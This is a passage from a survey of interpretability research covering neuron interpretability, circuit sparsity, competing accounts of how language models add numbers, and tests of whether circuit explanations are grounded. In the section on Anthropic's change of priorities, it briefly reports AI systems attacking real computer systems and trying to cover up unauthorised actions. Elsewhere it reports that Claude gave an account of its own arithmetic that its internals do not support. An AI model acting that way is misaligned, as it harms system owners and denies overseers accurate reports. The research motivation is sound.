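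But 200 neurons are still too many for a short explanation, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also selected the connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. A small circuit also isn't necessarily consistent across prompts or specific to its task.

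Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that superposition had been the wrong explanation from the start. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. When Cammarata retrained that paper's image model with later architectural improvements, but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before. In Cammarata's view, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts has usually grown by small steps from one concept to its neighbours. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

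Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that about 7% more have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata calls the 90% figure preliminary and says it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

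*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

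They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test used random text for comparison, which made it easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects. In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture much of what strong activations do, and Tigges and colleagues make a weaker claim about the rest.

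A neuron that seems to fire on unrelated inputs can also make more sense once we look at what it writes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. Its automatic description, which covers only when the neuron activates, doesn't include the name.

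Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, so they may have missed concepts that don't correspond to a single word. A circuit for one fact can still have many parts. Although the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got it wrong.

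Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from a single model. To see how sparsity changes with size, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token if the loss is to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still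 rose about 20-fold:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's figure also leaves out part of the model. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still fairly sparse.

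Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because a neuron in an expert can fire only on the tokens that the router sends there. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from grouping the tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

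These numbers are consistent with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because that circuit has to account for one difference between paired sentences, while the neurons in the table have to preserve the model's predictions on ordinary text. The numbers suggest that a full account of a single prediction gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron has a clear label. For explaining everything a large model does, the number of neurons is therefore a bigger concern than their share. The numbers don't show that any particular neuron is hard to interpret.

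### Training models to have simpler circuits

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forces most of a model's weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, whereas a neuron in GPT-2 small reads from and writes to all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. Unlike sparse features, which reduce the number of active units, sparse weights reduce the number of possible connections between units. The neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues still have many such connections.

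The study found small circuits for simple tasks, and their parts often matched natural concepts. But for a given model size, sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though the researchers found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the models people use have. A circuit in a specially trained model is direct evidence only about that model, and the attempts to use such models to explain ordinary ones were preliminary.

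### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had moved away from this goal over the previous year. It now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of abstraction.

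Lindsey, who also led the Dallas study, gives several reasons. The team needs to understand misaligned behaviour now and catch it during training and use. Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so methods that inspect activations are more urgent. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the model was thinking at the time.

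Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly.

Lindsey's reasons concern urgency and don't show that models can't be decomposed. Still, they are consistent with how attribution graphs have performed. Attribution graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and an investigator can't choose which incident to explain, so they will often be of little help.

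## Rival accounts of how language models add numbers

Several research groups have combined causal localization with decoding to explain how language models answer "36+59=". Their accounts variously describe rotations around circles, many simple rules, two parallel paths, and a calculation that happens only at the last token. Some describe the same computation at different levels, and others concern different models.

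### A small network that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set the standard for such explanations. They recovered almost the whole algorithm of a one-layer transformer trained only to add two numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 36 + 59 is 95, but 95 + 40 is 22. The network works in three steps:

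1. It turns each number n into the angle 2πkn/113, for a few whole numbers k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It adds the angles of a and b using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer c by how well its angle matches that of the sum:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the values of k

With k = 1, the angles for 36 and 59 are 114.7° and 188.0°, which add up to 302.7°, the angle for 95. The cosine of the difference between this sum and a candidate answer's angle is 1 for 95 and 0.998 for 96, so a single value of k hardly separates neighbouring answers. If the network also uses k = 40, an error of 1 shifts the angle for that k by 127°, and the two cosines add up to 2 for 95 but only 0.39 for 96. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), these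 transformers use three to eight such frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies instead of neurons. The algorithm also explained why the network first memorizes its training examples and much later seems to learn the general rule all at once. The parts that carry out the rotation had been growing gradually before the jump.

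Although this network had only one task, more than one algorithm can perform it. Other training settings produce networks that add with a different algorithm, which researchers call "Pizza" to distinguish it from the original "Clock".

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that pretrained language models also use the Clock algorithm. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

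In their account, a model represents a number a by its position along a line and on four circles:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a matrix that they fit to the activations. A line and a circle together make a helix, because the point moves forward as it goes round. To add 36 and 59, the model has to find these positions:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum |
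|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Period 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The circles alone can't distinguish 95 from 195, but the position along the line can.

Kantamneni and Tegmark located the steps mainly in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14–18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into logits. Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching all the heads, and patching 11 of the 28 MLP blocks had 95% of the effect of patching all the blocks.

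The decoding evidence came from a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into regular waves. The transform of the activations for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with a different first number and patched in the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the logit of the original sum's correct answer by 7.21. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

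This is strong evidence for how the model represents the two numbers, but the evidence for rotation is weaker. A model that represents numbers as helices would also represent the sum as a helix, however it did the addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use the same trigonometric identity as the small network, but they couldn't isolate that step, and they note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't either. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

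### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied mainly Llama-3-8B, along with two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and reached a different conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that the models combine many memorized rules rather than use a single algorithm.

Suppose three neurons fire on "36+59=". One raises the logits of all numbers from 90 to 99 by 1, a second does the same for multiples of 5, and a third for odd numbers. Together they raise the logit of 95, the correct answer, by 3 and that of every other number by at most 2, although none of them computes the sum by itself.

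Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks, with a faithfulness of 0.96. They could decode the answer with a probe only at the last token, from layer 16 onwards, so they examined the neurons in the last 16 layers. The 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness.

To label a neuron, they plotted its activation for every pair of numbers and used the logit lens to see which answers it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 24, for example, fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers. They labelled 91% of the important neurons this way. That figure doesn't show that the labels are complete, because they wrote the categories after looking at activation patterns,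 and a label needs to overlap with a neuron's strongest prompts by only 60%.

The ablation tests are better evidence. Removing all neurons with a given label lowered accuracy more on prompts that fit the label than on others. The average drop was 29 percentage points, from 95%. Removing neurons with several labels that fit the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose labels didn't fit.

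Surprisingly, the prompts that Llama-3-8B got wrong matched more heuristics on average than the ones it got right. The neurons favoured the right answer only slightly more strongly when the model succeeded. The labels therefore help predict which ablations will hurt the model's performance on a prompt, but not which sums it will get wrong.

In July 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested whether three Llama-3 models use the same neurons when a calculation is rewritten as a word problem or as Python code. Overlap across the three formats was highest among the 50–100 most important neurons in each layer. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. But these neurons are in layers where a probe can already read the answer, so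 the copied activations may have contained the finished answer. The repair therefore shows that the formats share late-layer neurons, but leaves open what those neurons compute.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also analysed addition in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku for Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. They built an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph has two paths:

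- The rough path combines a feature for adding something near 57 into one for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The exact path starts from the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, so the two paths together give the right answer. The rough path has to be accurate to within 5, and it doesn't need a separate step for carrying the 1.

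Lindsey and colleagues labelled each feature using a plot of its activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers, the same kind of plot that Nikankin and colleagues used. They tested the exact path on a different kind of text, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the model has to predict the year 1995. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active here too. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 = 18 does.

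When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The attribution graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, but not this method. Attribution graphs leave things out, so this doesn't prove that Claude never carries, but Claude's description isn't evidence that it does.

### A calculation at the last token

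Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked when and where the model adds, instead of how it represents the numbers. They restricted Llama-3-8B in three stages:

1. In layers 0–14, no token receives information about the other numbers in the prompt. At layer 15, each token's activation is its average over prompts that have the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere.
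2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can attend to the earlier tokens, but they can't attend to one another.
3. From layer 17 on, the last token attends only to itself. (In stages 2 and 3, every token can also attend to the start-of-text token, because blocking this was devastating.)

For "36+59=", this means the model processes "36" and "59" separately for 15 layers, copies information about both to the "=" token in two layers, and does the remaining computation at that token.

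Faithfulness here is the share of the model's correct answers that stay correct under the restrictions. It was 0.995 for sums of three numbers and 0.854 for sums of two. The restrictions prevent Llama from computing A + B at the second number and adding C later, so it doesn't need that step to solve A + B + C, though it may still use it without the restrictions.

Separate tests confirmed the location. Blocking the last token's attention in layer 15 alone caused a large drop in performance on every task. Removing 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 still left 95.5% accuracy on sums of three numbers, and three important heads in these layers each attended to a different number. With the logit lens, the right answer became readable only around layer 24. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents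 re-examine this circuit, and one agent also explained components that were causally redundant.

The restricted model correctly answered every prompt of the form "The sum of A and B is" that the full model got right, but only 0.5% of the word problems and 0.1% of the Python prompts. Since the late neurons overlap across these formats, the difference probably lies in how the model finds the numbers and moves them to the last token.

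### Twenty-eight neurons that fit several accounts

In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem. A month later, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues connected several existing accounts in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). They studied Llama-3.1-8B on plain sums and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

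They first used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find subspaces for the two inputs and the answer at the last token. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, swapping either input on its own just before the MLP block in layer 18 worked over 95% of the time. Just after the block, swapping an input mostly failed but swapping the answer worked, so the block seems to combine the inputs.

To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Patching the answer subspace from the month question into a plain sum made the model answer 14 or 114 in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The answer 114 makes sense if the patch carries the sum on circles with periods of up to 100, since 14 and 114 have the same position on each circle.

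Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the block, write strongly to the subspace that holds the sum. Ablating them lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in that block lowered it only to 86%. Most of the smaller drop came from sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues may have missed some neurons that represent size.

Each of the 28 neurons fires at regular intervals as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to the circle with the same period. For example, one neuron fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, as in 36 + 59. Another fires only when two even numbers make an even sum. Ablating these two neurons shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

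The neuron for odd sums fits two of the accounts. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic for odd results, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it helps set the position on the circle of period 2. On circles with longer periods, several neurons push in different directions, and their combined push points to the sum.

These neurons also suggest how the model could do the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The trigonometric identity multiplies a function of one number by a function of the other. A neuron in Llama also multiplies two functions of its input. In problems about months, weekdays and hours, each function responds to a different number in about 17 of the 28 neurons. But in plain addition, both functions respond to both numbers. Swapping an input just before the block also worked only about 60% of the time, so the model may start combining 36 and 59 earlier.

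The circles may also be only part of the signal. Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the model's answer by moving the sum around them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the same work, therefore calls the account compelling but incomplete.

### Accounts of different models and prompts

Llama and GPT-J treat a number like 36 as one token. Qwen3-4B reads and writes one digit at a time, so it needs a different procedure. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this model on sums of three 10-digit numbers. It writes the leftmost digit first, before it has written the digits that determine the carry. They propose that the model estimates a continuous value Φ and rounds it down to get the carry:

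Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the tens digit of 36 + 59, Φ is (6 + 9)/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. For 36 + 64, Φ is exactly 1.0, so if the model's estimate is slightly too low, the model misses the carry and the digit is wrong by one.

This explains why the model's mistakes are often off by one. But the main evidence comes from probes and plots of the final layer, where the output digit is already determined, so it provides little information about how earlier layers estimate Φ.

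Models of the same design can also learn different methods if they are trained differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained from scratch on addition can learn several strategies when each number is a single token, and that their representations depend on the optimizer. When a number spans several tokens, training pushes the model towards representing numbers on circles.

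*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test of whether two models share a method. The test compares the models' internal representations after varying the components outside each circuit, and it doesn't require a description of the algorithm. For indirect object identification, average agreement was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. Running the same test on addition could show whether results from GPT-J are likely to apply to Llama.

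### Which accounts still conflict

| Account | Main model | What happens to 36 + 59 | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | GPT-J | The model rotates 36 and 59 to the position of 95 | How it combines the two helices |
| Heuristics | Llama-3-8B | Many neurons each favour a set of answers that includes 95 | Whether late neurons need more than the sum |
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Near 92" and "ends in 5" leave 95 | How common this method is |
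| Last token | Llama-3-8B | Layers 15 and 16 copy both numbers to "=", where the model adds them | How it adds them |
| 28 neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 18 finds the position of 95 on several circles | What else carries the sum |

The last-token account is compatible with all the others, because it describes where the model adds and not how. Two of the studies also found similar layers to be important in GPT-J. Mamidanna and colleagues got their best result by letting information move in layers 9–16, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found most of the copying heads in layers 9–14. But only 65% of GPT-J's correct sums stayed correct under the restrictions, so the last-token account is less complete for that model than for Llama.

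The two paths in Claude resemble the circles, since large circles give the rough size of a sum and the circle of period 10 gives its last digit. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar division in a 2024 study, where MLP blocks used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer and attention layers used fast waves for its remainders. The table of last digits in Claude may be a circle that the transcoder split into narrow features. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because Claude's weights aren't public.

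The circle and heuristic accounts do conflict. If the circles are the algorithm, layers after 18 in Llama-3.1-8B need only the sum, but Nikankin and colleagues also found late neurons that respond to one of the two numbers, for example to whether it is even. To test whether the model needs these neurons, researchers could replace the last token's residual stream after layer 18 with its average over all pairs that have the same sum, such as 36 + 59 and 47 + 48. This would keep the sum but remove most information about the original two numbers. If accuracy fell sharply, the late heuristics about single numbers would probably matter, although accuracy could also fall because the average is a state the model never normally reaches. If accuracy stayed high, researchers could then test whether the circles and the line are enough by keeping only them, at their normal size.

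The accounts also conflict on how models produce the tens digit. *Close enough?* reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even though some of the models they studied read a three-digit number as one token. In the two-path account, the tens digit instead comes from the rough size of the sum.

Anthropic's change from 1995 to 1998 doesn't distinguish these accounts, because 1998 keeps the other digits and is also the closest year to 1995 that ends in 8. A better test would start with 36 + 55 = 91 and swap in the last-digit signal from 12 + 37 = 49. Separate digit circuits would keep the 9 in the tens place and give 99. Combining the new last digit with a rough size near 91 would give 89, the closest number to 91 that ends in 9. Researchers could run this test on Llama-3.1-8B by swapping only the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

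## Judging whether an explanation is grounded

An explanation is grounded if its claims about location, meaning and interaction have each passed a causal test that could have refuted them. Reviewers, regulators and others who have to accept or reject an explanation often get only a diagram, some labels and a faithfulness score. The score depends on how the researchers ablated the rest of the model and doesn't test the labels, so neither it nor a large causal effect is enough to show that the explanation is grounded.

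### A causal effect without content

For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered two-choice questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential MLP neurons. Setting them to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group. One such group also lowered the logit difference by 24% on ten new questions.

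When Yavuz gave these neurons the activations they have on other capital questions, the logit difference stayed the same. Their activations barely change between questions; a typical one has a size of about 2.5 and varies by about 0.12. The model depends on this nearly constant signal, but there is no sign that it contains anything about Paris. The neurons are like head S in the model constructed earlier, which wrote the same value on every prompt.

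The random neurons were a fair control for whether the choice of neurons matters, but a researcher has to swap in content from another question to test whether the chosen neurons' content matters.

Yavuz did find evidence of content in a harder task that used riddles with an unstated middle step. For a riddle about *The Lion King*, the middle step is "Simba" and the answer is "Scar". Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three small models, patches of this kind made the model prefer the middle step to the answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. But patching in activations from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the logit difference, so part of the effect is general damage.

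### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that describes a task should contain mostly the same units from one example to the next, and it should differ from the circuits of unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, measures these two properties, consistency and specificity, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The procedure had four steps:

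1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, estimate every unit's causal effect and keep the top 10% of units as that example's circuit.
2. Put every unit that appears in at least half of these circuits into the task's circuit.
3. Measure reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
4. Zero-ablate the task's circuit and record the fall in accuracy on 200 new examples. Subtract the average fall on the same examples when ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The result is the specificity gap.

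If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 59 on average, the specificity gap is 1 point. The researchers ran this analysis twice, once using heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and once using single neurons. They also compared two ways of estimating causal effects.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
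| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own circuit. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur.

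Much of the low specificity probably comes from treating a whole MLP block as one unit. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 components. With integrated gradients, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Each Gemma 2 2B circuit must therefore contain most of the model's MLP blocks, and removing those would ruin performance on almost any task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text.

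The researchers also ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So readers can't assume that a circuit of large components is specific to its task.

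Low reuse of neurons across questions is weaker evidence against an explanation than it seems. A model could answer two questions about state capitals by the same steps, using neurons for Texas in one and neurons for California in the other. A description of the neurons' roles could then be right even though a fixed list of neurons would describe the task badly. Learned features also had low reuse. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

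Neuron circuits can also miss the mechanism entirely. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on the task unchanged, which makes sense if attention heads perform most of the computation.

### When discovery methods disagree

The same study compared the circuits that integrated gradients and RelP found for the same task. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits overlapped by only 0.23, while the integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Overlap here means the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. If each circuit had 23 components, the two methods' circuits would share about 9, and the two tasks' circuits would share 16 or 17.

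Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined how such disagreements would affect a written conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, so two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions about the same model. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of discovery method, ablation, measure, size threshold and prompts, all taken from published work. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how large the circuit is.

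Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it came mainly from late layers. Holding the measure fixed lowered disagreement to 59%. Leaving size out of the statement and comparing only circuits of equal size lowered it to 27%.

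The 27% is the fairer figure, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. Random circuits, compared in the same way, disagreed 38% of the time, so the discovered circuits do carry some information. Mahale tested only one model on one task, and the statements are crude. The IOI circuit has heads from the first layer to the last, and a small circuit may capture only one end of it, so "early" and "late" can both be partly right. Even so, a regulator who received only one of these statements could not know that another analyst might have filed the other.

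Two circuits can also look different and do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words differed, and so did circuits from repeated extractions at the same frequency. Yet each circuit largely worked on words of the other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

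To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the tests then found differences in both structure and function.

The behaviour of Mahale's circuits was almost uncorrelated, so they were not interchangeable in this way. This may be because a third of them had just 10 connections, probably too few to do the task properly. So when two analysts present different circuits, it is worth running each on the other's prompts before deciding that they disagree about the mechanism.

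### One network, many valid explanations

Many explanations of the same network can score perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

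They also proposed algorithms first, then used interchange interventions to look for the algorithms' variables in the network. They tried only two algorithms, found 159 ways to align them perfectly with the network, and could not rule out either one.

One activation can have two valid labels. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we treat every activation above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "at least one input is 1". If we set the threshold at 1.5 instead, it computes "both inputs are 1". Either function can be a step towards computing XOR.

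As each hidden layer went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so networks that compute more functions may allow fewer explanations, but even these networks had many.

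Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They repeatedly searched for circuits that perform IOI, penalizing any connection that an earlier circuit had used. Two of the circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, each gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on 100% of prompts. They also found a circuit of only three connections, and for each connection they could find other good circuits that lacked it. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many.

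That conclusion seems too strong for these two circuits. Removing the circuit with 1,158 connections leaves all but 96 of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism in the intact model, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the remaining connections outside the second circuit interfere with it.

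The three-connection circuit must solve the task differently from the route Wang and colleagues traced, which needs at least four connections to run from the input through a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover to the output. Because the search set almost the whole model to zero, it may have found a method that the model doesn't normally use.

Yavuz's riddles give more direct evidence of alternatives. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer, patching either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons was enough to change it. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

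Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may only need to predict and control the model, in which case it doesn't have to be unique. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues defended the directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) partly on these grounds.

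The reply is convincing as long as the rival explanations predict the same results for everything the user plans to do. It fails for someone who wants to switch off a behaviour by removing a circuit, because a second circuit could still produce the behaviour. When rival explanations make different predictions, as the circle and heuristic explanations of addition do, researchers can usually design an experiment to distinguish between them.

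*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two sources of the problem. One is underspecification, where many descriptions fit the same observations, so researchers should restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. The other is overdetermination, where several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, so researchers need more targeted interventions.

Heads P and Q in the model constructed earlier are a case of overdetermination, since either head is enough on its own. A circuit of P alone and a circuit of Q alone are equally small and equally faithful, so their scores give no reason to prefer one. Neither circuit is a correct account, because each leaves out the fact that the other head is also enough.

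### Comparing an explanation with chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model. A probe applied to BERT with random weights still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A random network hasn't learned anything about sentiment, but its activations still depend on the words in the text.

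The remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights, as with the flexible alignment maps discussed earlier. A partly trained copy, or one with a single randomized block, can test a narrower alternative explanation.

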